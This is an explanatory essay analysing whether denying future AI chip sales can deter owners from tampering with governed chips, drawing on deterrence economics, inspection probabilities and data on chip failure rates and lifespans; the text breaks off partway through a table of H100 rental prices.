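# Cutting off future chip supply as a penalty for tampering with governed AI chips

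## Governed chips, tampering and the threat to stop selling more

Developers train and run large AI systems on AI accelerators, processors built to do the vast amount of arithmetic these systems need. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. Unlike data and algorithms, the chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, and governments now use controls on them to influence AI as a whole. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. Some researchers propose going further and building rules into the chips themselves. Such a chip could report on its use or block certain uses, and inspectors would occasionally check that its owner had not tampered with it.

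One proposed penalty for tampering with governed AI chips is to stop selling the owner more. The owner keeps the chips it has, so the strength of the threat depends on how much it needs new ones. The argument for this penalty is that AI chips become outdated so quickly that no owner can rely on a stockpile for long. If that is wrong, an owner can buy many chips, tamper with them, and lose little when sales stop.

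### What a governed chip does

A governed chip is an AI accelerator with built-in functions that report or limit its use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one general design, the flexHEG, in which a second processor shares a protective enclosure with the accelerator and produces verifiable records of what the accelerator does. An owner could use those records to prove roughly where its chips are, or how much computation a training run took, without handing over the model. The second processor could also enforce rules, such as a limit on the computation that goes into any one model.

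*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the same distinction between reporting and limiting. Under "verification", the chip's user makes a claim that another party can check. An "operating licence" goes further because a security module blocks the chip from working unless it holds a current key from the manufacturer or a regulator, much as some software stops working when the subscription lapses.

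Governed chips in the full sense are still a proposal, though parts of them already exist. Ansari (2026), surveying 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator released in 2022, counts its own operations and can sign statements about its own state. But engineers built those features with a different attacker in mind. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip security has mostly protected users against outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker and has the chip in its own building. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection, and Ansari allows about four more years for the resulting chips to spread widely. Any owner will therefore still hold ordinary accelerators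 long after the first governed chips go on sale.

### Why designers settle for evidence

Ideally, a governed chip would be tamper-proof, meaning that no interference succeeds or that the chip destroys its own secrets at the first attempt. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports limited evidence that such protection works in practice, and fitting it to a modern accelerator at an affordable price remains an open problem. A tamper-evident chip meets a lower standard. A determined attacker may defeat it, but the attack leaves traces that an inspector can find.

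Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that their enclosures could not, at least at first, be considered perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access, so they add random inspections. Ansari reaches the same view from the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of nuclear material and sends inspectors to check them. Those accounts and inspections make diversion likely to be discovered, though still possible.

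An inspection of this kind starts from a registry of who owns which chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a visit, preferably at short notice, in which inspectors name a random sample of chips by their identifiers, the data centre's operator produces them, and the inspectors check them for signs of tampering. Inspectors need to see only enough chips to catch at least one from each large training run, which is the aim Shavit (2023) sets out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

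If an owner has altered *n* chips and inspectors examine each chip with probability *p*, the chance that they examine at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Aarne and Petrie apply this to the testing of newly made devices and find that sampling one in a thousand gives a 63% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, the chance is 95% for 3,000 altered chips and under 10% for 100. Random inspection is therefore a decent guard against secret large-scale training, which takes a great many chips, but a poor one against misuse that takes a handful.

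All of that depends on inspectors seeing the chips they asked for and recognising an altered one, which they may not do. A 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro alleges that conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. That case concerned smuggling, but inspectors looking for tampering could be deceived in the same way. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the case and still rate on-site inspection as highly effective, though invasive, costly and best kept for high-risk exports.

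How much security is enough depends on the attacker, and CNAS distinguishes three settings. O'Gara and colleagues quote the definitions:

- In a *minimally adversarial* setting attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.
- In a *covertly adversarial* one they will spend substantial sums to defeat the mechanism but still want to avoid getting caught.
- In an *openly adversarial* one they will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

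CNAS judges that tamper evidence could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible, and treats full tamper-proofing as a later goal that would make inspections less necessary. By the definitions, that condition best fits the covert setting, along with the easier minimal setting. A covert attacker is capable of tampering but fears that inspectors will discover it, whereas an open attacker has no reason to worry about leaving traces and may not let inspectors in.

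These settings depend partly on the penalty for tampering. Owners hide tampering to avoid the consequences of discovery, so without a penalty, an owner who would have been covert has no reason to hide. The penalty is therefore part of what makes a tamper-evident chip secure.

### Detection needs a consequence

Avellar and Grunewald write that the ten verification methods they review detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. Suspicions still have to be investigated, and confirmed breaches still have to be followed by enforcement action. Under US law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can already fine foreign companies, and the Justice Department can indict people and seek their extradition. These measures matter to a reseller with business in the United States, but much less to a company protected by its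 own government, and hardly at all to a government.

Supply denial, or a cutoff, needs no cooperation from the offending owner, because suppliers only have to refuse to sell it more accelerators. The cutoff does not affect the owner's chip stock, meaning the accelerators it already holds.

Unlike a supply cutoff, remote disabling affects chips that the owner already has. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes embedding thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each of which would check for an up-to-date authorisation. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that cover a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until the owner obtains another. In one version that Ansari reports, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. An authority could punish a tamperer by refusing to renew the authorisation or licence.

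Switching off the chips looks like a much stronger sanction than cutting off supply, because it works within one licence period, whereas a cutoff works only as the existing chips age. There are still two reasons to think a cutoff is useful. First, the switch is inside the chip, so it is only as reliable as the chip's protection, and an owner who has tampered with chips has already defeated some of that protection. A shutdown would disable the chips the owner had left alone, but perhaps not the altered ones, and certainly not older accelerators that never had a switch. A refusal to sell works whatever the condition of the chips. Second, whoever can switch off other countries' chips has leverage over them that many states will find unacceptable. Ansari considers this the principal objection to the switch. A buyer who would reject a chip with a foreign off-switch might still accept one with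 a seal and occasional inspections, and for that buyer, refusing further sales may be the only supply-side penalty available.

### The narrow supply chain

A cutoff is useless as a penalty if the owner can buy equivalent chips from somebody else. It probably often can't, because production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs its accelerators, but TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them and does much of the packaging that joins each processor to its memory. Nearly all of that memory, a stacked type called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

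In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) compares this with the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of governments could agree to refuse sales and enforce the refusal. Belfield's group estimates that advanced AI chips are less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a refusal need not disrupt trade in ordinary electronics.

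A customer who cannot buy chips may try to make them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists controls on lithography machines and materials such as silicon wafers, as well as on chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that building a chip supply chain in secret would be very difficult, but China is building one openly. Ansari warns that the leverage of export controls depends on chip manufacturing being concentrated, and would shrink if it became less so.

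Another weakness is that a few governments can decide on a cutoff, but a very large number of sellers would have to carry it out. Few firms make the chips, and the largest, TSMC, sells to chip designers rather than to the data-centre owner whom a cutoff is supposed to punish. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through server builders such as Dell and Lenovo, then a few large distributors, and then what Avellar and Grunewald call a diffuse network of small resellers around the world. Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what those resellers do unless they know of an intended diversion.

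### The Secure Chips Agreement

The fullest proposal for making chip sales conditional on good behaviour is Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. His paper is dated September 2024 and appeared as a preprint in July 2025. Belfield models the agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose Article III allows exports of nuclear material only to states that comply with IAEA safeguards. He proposes an International AI Agency that would set and check safeguards for the largest AI projects. Parties to the agreement would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

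The agreement would grow in four phases. The first creates a registry with a unique identifier for every advanced chip, which could begin with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). In the second, suppliers document the chain of custody and submit to random audits. The third requires chips to carry hardware features such as location verification. The parties withhold chips from states outside the safeguards only in the fourth phase. Exclusion need not be permanent, since the parties can reassess a state that comes into compliance. This matters for deterrence and repair, because an offender that can never buy chips again has nothing to gain by readmitting inspectors.

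The plan includes both kinds of sanction. Remote enforcement, a third-phase feature, would switch off diverted chips, while a state that stays outside the rules or breaks them would be denied chips. Belfield also describes a domestic version, in which a government would prevent a company that refuses oversight from accumulating the chips needed for a frontier training run.

Tampering is one way to fail an audit under this scheme. Belfield wants inspectors to check randomly chosen chips or racks for interference with the monitoring features, and interference would presumably count against a finding of compliance. His outline leaves open how many altered chips it would take for a state to lose access, and whether a whole country should lose its supply over what one company did. The second question is awkward because the agreement is with states, but firms own most of the chips.

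Other writers also attach conditions to chips, but they differ on how to punish a breach. CNAS recommends export licences that depend on the device's security features and destination, and would use operating licences, a form of remote disabling, against a user who refuses a legally required verification. O'Gara and colleagues stress the reward, which is that regulators might have less need to extend export controls to more countries if they could be confident about how owners use their chips. Aarne and Petrie come closest to the case of tampering. Their account of how to defend governed chips concentrates on detection because they assume that "various forms of retaliation" will deter any attack that inspectors can detect. They also note that a system which only verifies would generally depend on some non-technical punishment. A supply cutoff is an obvious candidate for that punishment.

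Belfield expects the threat to work even on an owner with a full data centre, because "state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile". He argues that technical progress puts each generation out of date "in a matter of years or even months", so companies have to keep buying, and those denied new chips can't compete at the frontier. He offers no figures for this. His whole case assumes that computing power will keep driving AI progress, and he grants that large algorithmic improvements, or advances in training across scattered sites, would weaken it. He also expects a ban to encourage smuggling and domestic production, but thinks that smuggling would be small and that domestic production would take years, if not decades, to succeed.

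The nuclear comparison shows how much the penalty in the Secure Chips Agreement depends on chips becoming obsolete. A power reactor uses up its fuel, so an operator without fresh supplies must eventually shut down. An accelerator uses up nothing that its seller controls. After a cutoff, the old chips still calculate as fast as before, and their owner falls behind only because rivals buy better ones. That is a serious loss for a company racing to train the best model, but it may be a mild one for an owner who mainly wants to keep running a model it has already trained. Belfield's range of "years or even months" is also very wide for a penalty that takes hold only as the chips age. If they fall behind within months, a tamperer has little time to profit from what it did, but if they take several years, it may already have achieved what it wanted.

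## How a supply cutoff is meant to deter

A cutoff deters tampering only if the owner expects to lose more from it than it gains by tampering. The threat works when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that inspectors detect the tampering and suppliers go on to punish it, *L* is what the cutoff costs the owner, and *G* is what the owner gains by tampering.

Much of the research on AI agreements concerns *p*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements, but it covers only the technical mechanisms and leaves penalties to the institution that would run the agreement. Three of the eight include export controls on AI chips, which the paper classes as a way to keep new chips inside the monitored system. One of those three, the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,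 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), lists chip export controls alongside sanctions and visa bans. If an offender would face several penalties at once, *L* is their sum, and the cutoff needs to provide only part of it. The calculations below assume the harder case, in which the cutoff is the whole penalty.

### Where the inequality comes from

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that economists could explain crime without a special theory of criminal character. He assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Suppose an offence brings in *Y*, and the offender has a probability *p* of being convicted and fined *f*. The offender gets *Y* − *f* if convicted and *Y* otherwise, an average of *Y* − *pf*. Someone who cares only about the average will offend if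 *Y* is larger than *pf*. In an example from Stigler (1974), *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine is an expected punishment of $100.

Replacing *Y* with *G* and *f* with *L* gives the rule for chips. The offender keeps *Y* even when convicted, which fits tampering quite well because a model trained on altered chips still exists after inspectors find the chips. A cutoff therefore cannot deter anyone if the loss it causes is smaller than the gain from tampering, however good the inspections are. If *p* is 0.5, the loss has to be more than twice the gain.

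In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya applies the same rule to AI treaties and credits it to the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cankaya thinks the rule favours the defender, because a party that wants to stay hidden has to succeed every time, whereas an openly hostile one can attack as often as it likes.

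That is encouraging about detection, but *p* also covers everything that must happen after detection. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding altered chips and an 80% chance of establishing that the damage was deliberate, and suppliers have a 70% chance of acting on the finding. Then *p* is only about 0.5. The owner could also lower *p* through practice. Cankaya points out that an attacker can secretly test methods on a replica and use only those that work reliably.

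False alarms weaken the threat too. Cankaya notes that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether cheating or a malfunction caused it. If suppliers would wrongly cut off an honest owner with probability *q*, that owner's expected loss is *q* × *L*. Only the difference between a tamperer's expected loss and an honest owner's, (*p* − *q*) × *L*, discourages tampering. Stigler argues similarly that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it narrows the gap between the expected punishments of the guilty and the innocent. So acting on weaker evidence won't necessarily strengthen the threat, since it can raise *q* as well as *p*.

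Stigler also warned against penalties that are the same for every size of offence. If a thief will lose a hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. A cutoff of fixed length has this fault. Random inspection is already very likely to expose an owner who has altered 3,000 chips. Altering 30,000 would add little to that risk and nothing to the penalty, but the gain might be much larger. So an owner who is going to tamper at all has a reason to do it on a large scale, unless the suppliers make the cutoff longer for larger offences.

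### What the owner loses

The cutoff takes away future purchases, so *L* depends on how many chips the owner would have bought and how much it cares about the years when it would have bought them. Becker similarly measures the cost of a prison sentence as the discounted sum of the prisoner's forgone earnings, plus a value for lost freedom and consumption. He adds that the same sentence costs more to someone who could have earned more outside prison. By the same logic, an owner loses more from a cutoff if it had planned to buy more chips.

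Some of the lost chips will be replaced. Substitution means buying from domestic or other willing producers, and leakage means getting the denied computing power anyway, through smuggling or rental abroad. If the owner would have bought *B* units a year, substitution covers a share *s* and leakage a share *k*, then

*L* = Σ *d*^*t* × *B* × (1 − *s* − *k*)

summed over the years *t* = 1 to *T* of the cutoff. The discount factor *d* is the weight the owner gives to a loss one year away compared with the same loss today.

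Suppose an owner would have bought 100 units a year and faces a three-year cutoff. It can replace 30% of those purchases with other chips and obtain another 10% through leakage. Its discount factor is 0.8.

| Year | Planned purchases | Substitution and leakage | Shortfall | Discount | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.80 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.64 | 38.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.512 | 30.7 |
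| Total | 300 | 120 | 180 | | 117.1 |

The loss is about 117 units, compared with 195 if there were no substitutes or leakage. With *p* at 0.5, the expected loss is about 59 units. This owner would therefore tamper with its chips if it valued doing so at 70 units, but not at 50.

Both sides of the inequality have to use the same unit. That unit should be a chip's value to the owner minus its price, because an owner that can't buy chips keeps the money it would have spent on them. For a buyer that barely makes a profit on its chips, this difference may be very small. The shares for substitution and leakage need a similar correction, because a domestic chip that does half the work replaces only half a chip.

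A supply cutoff is a penalty only if both sides expect to do business again. After a one-off sale, the supplier has nothing left to withhold. Game theorists analyse this as a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other repeatedly and either can stop if the other cheats. A party that cheats gains once but can lose the benefit of every later round, so the parties can keep cooperating without a court to enforce the agreement if the later rounds matter enough to them.

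For a permanent cutoff, the discounted years add up to *d* / (1 − *d*), which is 4 when *d* is 0.8. The owner in the example would lose 240 units, only about twice the loss from a three-year cutoff, because it gives little weight to distant years. If the owner expected suppliers to resume sales after one year, the loss would be 48.

The penalty a cutoff can impose is therefore limited in a way that fines and prison terms may not be. Becker shows that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely harshly. Suppliers can't make up for poor inspections this way, because they can withhold no more than the owner would have bought. Even a permanent cutoff with no substitution or leakage would cost this owner 400 units, and a 5% chance of that is an expected loss of 20.

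The decision also depends somewhat on the owner's attitude to risk. A cautious owner, for whom losing its supply would be a disaster, may decide not to tamper even when *p* × *L* is a little below *G*, while one that likes risk may tamper even when it is above *G*. Becker finds that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its severity, and he cites studies of American felonies in which the chance of punishment usually had the larger effect. It is unclear whether the same is true of companies and governments.

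### Buying ahead

The first year accounts for 48 of the 117 units, more than either of the others, and is the easiest to prepare for. If the owner stockpiles enough chips beforehand to cover its first-year shortfall, the loss drops to about 69 units and the expected loss to about 35. Tampering worth 50 units, which the threat would have deterred without the stockpile, is then worthwhile. The minimum *p* needed to deter it rises from 0.43 to 0.72.

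The reserve does not have to be enormous. Substitution and leakage provide 40 of the units the owner needs in the first year, which leaves a shortfall of 60. A reserve of 120 units would cover that shortfall for two years and cut the expected loss to about 15.

The main disadvantage of stockpiling is that stored chips lose value as they age. Belfield's claim that advanced chips are hard to stockpile is relevant here. If a chip bought a year early is worth 30% less to the owner by the time it is needed, 60 stored units are worth only as much as 42 new ones, and the loss is about 84 units instead of 69. The reserve is still well worth having on that assumption, but it might not be if chips aged much faster.

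An owner that plans to tamper should therefore buy more chips than usual first, so a jump in orders may be a warning sign. In the example, the owner would have to buy 160 units in the year before tampering instead of 100. But the AI industry has been growing so fast that a 60% increase could pass for ordinary expansion. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. A patient owner could also spread the extra purchases over three years, at 20 units a year.

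Companies may also buy chips ahead for innocent reasons. They may fear a shortage or expect new export controls, as Huawei did when it built up stocks before American restrictions took full effect. An honest owner may stockpile in case a false alarm cuts off its supply. Large orders are probably better treated as a reason to inspect than as evidence of guilt.

Chips that an owner has bought but not installed would be a stronger sign, if inspectors could find them. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep chips with more total computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in one place outside a monitored facility, so inspectors could count any large reserve. But the owner could install the extra chips and use them from the start, and inspectors could not then tell the reserve from a bigger data centre.

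### Selling in small instalments

Suppliers can limit reserves by delivering chips in small instalments. If a supplier ships a whole year's chips at once, the owner can wait for the delivery and tamper the next day. The owner then has enough chips for the first year without having hoarded any, and the loss is 69 units. With quarterly deliveries, this covers only three months, and the loss is about 105 units. The supplier can also check the previous chips before each new delivery.

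The policy must limit an owner's total purchases as well as the size of each instalment, or the owner will just order more instalments. Somebody would therefore have to add up the owner's purchases from every seller, including those made through subsidiaries and resellers. Existing records would provide some of this information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed only to China as a whole, as well as chips belonging to smaller companies and unknown owners. A buyer trying to exceed its limit would presumably buy from this less visible part of the market.

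Instalments would be unpopular with customers. A developer building a large cluster wants all the chips when the building is ready, and its lenders want assurance that the chips will arrive. If the terms drove buyers towards other producers, a cutoff could deter them less. If quarterly deliveries led the owner in the example to raise its substitution from 30% to 50%, the loss from a cutoff would fall to about 70 units, no more than under yearly deliveries.

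### Owners with short horizons

The gains from tampering come early and the losses from the cutoff come later, so the threat is weaker against an owner that cares little about later years. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the loss in the example falls from 117 units to about 53, and the expected loss falls to 26. An owner that looks only one year ahead counts only the first year's loss of 48 units, and if it has stockpiled enough chips for that year, it loses nothing it cares about.

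Slow enforcement weakens the deterrent further. If inspectors take a year to find the tampering, so the cutoff begins a year later, the patient owner discounts the whole penalty by one more year, and that owner's expected loss falls from 59 to 47. For the owner with a discount factor of 0.5, it falls from 26 to 13.

An owner may be short-sighted because it is close to bankruptcy or fighting a war. But a perfectly patient owner will act the same way if it thinks its supply will soon end regardless. Suppose the owner in the example sees a 30% chance each year that it will permanently lose its supply for political reasons, whatever it does. Its effective discount factor is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and the loss it expects from tampering drops to about 63 units. Suppliers therefore weaken their own threat if they keep changing the rules for compliant customers.

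In the extreme case, the owner is already cut off and has no supply left to lose. In 2024, Belfield described the controls then in place as closing off all of China's access to advanced chips, and presented his proposed agreement as a way for China to regain some of it. Suppliers would have to resume sales to such a buyer before they could threaten to stop them.

An owner's time horizon can also shorten after it buys the chips. It may comply for years while it needs new deliveries, then decide that the next few months matter more than anything after, perhaps because it expects a decisive lead in AI. It may then not even hide the tampering, and tamper evidence alone no longer deters it. Petrie and Aarne therefore want promises about future use to be backed by an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in, so that the owner can't simply remove the safeguards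 once it stops caring about the penalty.

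## How long the chips already held stay useful

After a cutoff, the owner has a frozen stock, one that receives no new chips. The stock shrinks as chips break. Working chips can also lose their economic value, because a chip is worth running only if its output is worth more than its power and upkeep. Evidence up to late 2026 indicates that accelerators fail at a low rate and that even six-year-old ones earn well above their running costs.

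### Failures in large clusters

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on H100s, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the number of chips at 16,384 and attributes 148 of the interruptions to faulty accelerators and 72 to their high-bandwidth memory. Those 220 faults equal 1.3% of the number of chips in 54 days, or about 9% in a year at that rate.

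Meta's 9% figure is based on interruptions to a job, not on chips it had to throw away. In this kind of training all the chips work in step, so one fault can stop the whole job even if a restart clears it. Most memory faults don't require a new chip, because an H100 can swap a faulty row of memory for a spare one when it next resets. If the 9% were permanent losses, a frozen stock would be down to 62% of its chips after five years.

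One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta run on about 32,000 accelerators, in which engineers traced all 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers. Faults in the accelerators' processors and memory caused 213 of the run's 678 interruptions. Assuming eight accelerators per server, the reported rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day implies that the run lasted about 74 days, which puts the yearly rate of these faults at about 3.3 per 100 accelerators. The true rate is probably a little higher, because some of another 122 interruptions, which came from devices on the servers' internal connections, also involved accelerators.

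Counts of replaced chips are better evidence of permanent loss. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, an academic supercomputer in Illinois. Its operators replaced 4 of 448 A100s (the H100's predecessor) in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.4% and 0.8% a year. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors over those 895 days, so only about one error in 3,700 led to a replacement.

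Two replaced H100s are too few to estimate the replacement rate precisely, and a standard 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's H100s also had a fairly light workload, averaging 41% utilisation. They had already recorded eight failed attempts to remap faulty memory, while the A100s had none in a much longer period. An H100 on Delta has 2.4 times the memory of an A100 but no more spare rows, which could matter more as the chips age.

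No H100 is yet seven years old, so evidence of long-run wear must come from earlier chips. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 accelerators that ran in the Titan supercomputer over nearly seven years. The first failure was a lost connection to the server for 1,127 of them and an uncorrectable memory error for 3,093. About 22% failed at least once, or roughly 3.5% a year if all of them ran throughout, though some of those failures may have been repairable. Zeoli cites a much better record for 27,756 V100s, a generation older than the A100, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Of these, 0.4% had an uncorrectable memory error in five and a half years of heavy use.

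The table applies three of these rates to a frozen stock, as if every fault destroyed a chip.

| Source of the yearly rate | Rate | Left after 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 replacements on Delta | 0.8% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| First failures on Titan | 3.5% | 90% | 84% | 75% |
| Llama 3 interruptions | 9% | 75% | 62% | 47% |

The Llama 3 rate is the least realistic of these for permanent loss. It may also reflect early faults, since new clusters tend to contain more defective chips, as the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) mentions about its own training. Failures may become more common again as chips age. Industry sources in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, say that some H100s and A100s in China have run around the clock for years and now fail more often. They estimate that a chip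 runs for two to five years before it needs repair. A permanent loss of 1% to 3% a year seems a reasonable guess for heavily used chips, if somebody can still repair them.

### What else suppliers can withhold

A cutoff could cover repairs and replacements as well as new chips. Nvidia usually replaces chips that prove defective under its warranty, which normally lasts three years, but it can't legally do so for restricted chips in China. Losing vendor repairs could be serious, because far more equipment needs servicing than is scrapped. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many of the faults needing repair by the vendor.

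Owners in China have found other repairers. According to BNN Bloomberg, around a dozen small firms offered the service in 2025, and one repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. It charged $1,400 to $2,800 a chip. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives a black-market price of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100 at the time, so a repair cost about 3% to 6% of the price of another chip. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted chips without the company's support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the demand for repairs suggests many owners disagree.

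Repair shops in China replace fans and other broken parts, and they diagnose faults in memory and circuit boards. Shilov writes in *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* that nobody can repair a cracked processor or a chip whose layers have separated, but that these failures are relatively rare. A strict cutoff would also try to stop the trade in parts. It would probably work best on high-bandwidth memory, because so few companies make it, and worst on fans and capacitors.

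Suppliers could also refuse to sell networking equipment, which links the accelerators so that they can work on one job. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month, and 0.051% of those switches crashed or had critical errors. An owner with 1,000 such switches would expect about six serious switch failures a year. Even if each failure destroyed a switch, 30 spares would last about five years. Refusing to sell networking equipment would therefore do little to an existing cluster, though it could stop the owner from enlarging it with chips from elsewhere.

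Operators, however, need software support constantly. Training hardware uses the latest techniques and requires frequent bug fixes, security patches, and firmware and driver updates (*TrainMover*, 2024). During the Llama 3 run, maintenance such as firmware upgrades interrupted training at least once a day. A cluster would keep running without these updates, but its faults would stay unfixed. In Meta's later run, a firmware bug caused a growing number of storage drives to stop accepting new data. An owner cut off from support would have to work around such a bug itself or replace the drives.

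Software also causes a large share of the problems. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) classifies 46% of maintenance tickets at a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 accelerators as software faults, 41% as hardware faults and 13% as problems with the building or its environment. Good engineers can fix many software faults themselves. They may also get updates from someone who is still a customer, since software is easier to copy than hardware. Designers could make governed chips accept only updates issued for a particular owner, but an owner that has tampered with its chips may have disabled that check too.

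Every owner loses support eventually. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of its programming platform, CUDA, eight years after the chip came out. For a recently bought chip, a cutoff could end support several years sooner.

### Using part of the stock for spares

An owner can keep some chips in reserve to replace ones that fail. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports training an openly documented language model on 60 servers with eight accelerators each, with four more servers in reserve. When a server failed, the team replaced it with a spare and restarted from the latest saved copy of the model. Cui and colleagues estimate that a cluster like Delta would need about 5% extra capacity to keep its jobs running 99.9% of the time.

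After a cutoff, an owner can also take some servers apart to repair the others. Suppose it has 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers of eight, and 100 accelerators fail permanently in a year. If the failures are random, they will affect about 97 servers. An owner that used only complete servers would have to retire all 97, losing about 770 accelerators, most of which still work. If it instead dismantled 13 of them and used their working chips to replace the failed ones in the rest, it would still have 1,237 complete servers and would lose about 1% of its capacity rather than nearly 8%. The dismantled servers would also provide spare power supplies, drives and network cards.

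At that rate, the owner would still have 95% of its capacity after five years. At 3% a year, it would have 86%. Repairing servers with parts from dismantled ones works much less well if the same part wears out in every server at about the same time, because the dismantled servers' parts will be worn out too. It also wastes working parts where the maker has joined several components into one module. Each of Delta's H100s shares a module with a general-purpose processor, so a failure in one may mean replacing both.

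### How long companies expect chips to last

A company spreads the cost of a machine over its expected useful life, a practice called depreciation. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. Expecting a longer life raises reported profit now without any change to the chip.

Large cloud companies used to depreciate servers over three or four years and now commonly do so over five or six (Cooper 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). In early 2025, Amazon shortened the depreciation period for some of its equipment from six years to five because of the pace of AI development. In the same reporting season, Meta lengthened the period for most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years. That change added $2.6 billion to Meta's 2025 earnings of $60.5 billion, according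 to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*.

In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest companies of overstating the useful lives of their equipment. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice one of the more common frauds of the modern era. Cooper is not persuaded. Accounting rules define a machine's useful life as the time a particular company expects to use it, so Amazon and Meta can both be right. Companies that replace servers early should also deduct the expected resale value from the cost they depreciate. And mistakes eventually show up in the accounts, as may have happened at Amazon, which took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it retired early.

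Zeoli also finds six years plausible but objects to spreading the cost evenly over those years, because a chip earns most of its money early. He estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $14,700 in its third, and would earn about $12,000 a year over the next three. Rajgopal warns that old chips can still work even if the accounts are wrong or the investment earns too little.

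This dispute matters less to the owner of a frozen stock, which has already bought its chips and only has to decide whether to keep them running. A cloud company may retire a working server because a new one would make better use of the space and power. An owner that can't buy a new one has no such reason, so five or six years is closer to a minimum than a maximum for a frozen stock. Even companies that can buy new chips freely sometimes keep old ones longer than that. Zeoli notes that Google Cloud ran its last P100s until September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's Azure retired its V100s at eight years.

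### Rental and resale prices

H100 rental prices fell steeply for two years, then recovered. The table gives Zeoli's figures up to September 2026 and the October figure from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | Type of price | H100, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Rental | over $8 |
| Mid-2024 | Spot | $4.77 |
| Early 2025 | Spot | $3.60 |
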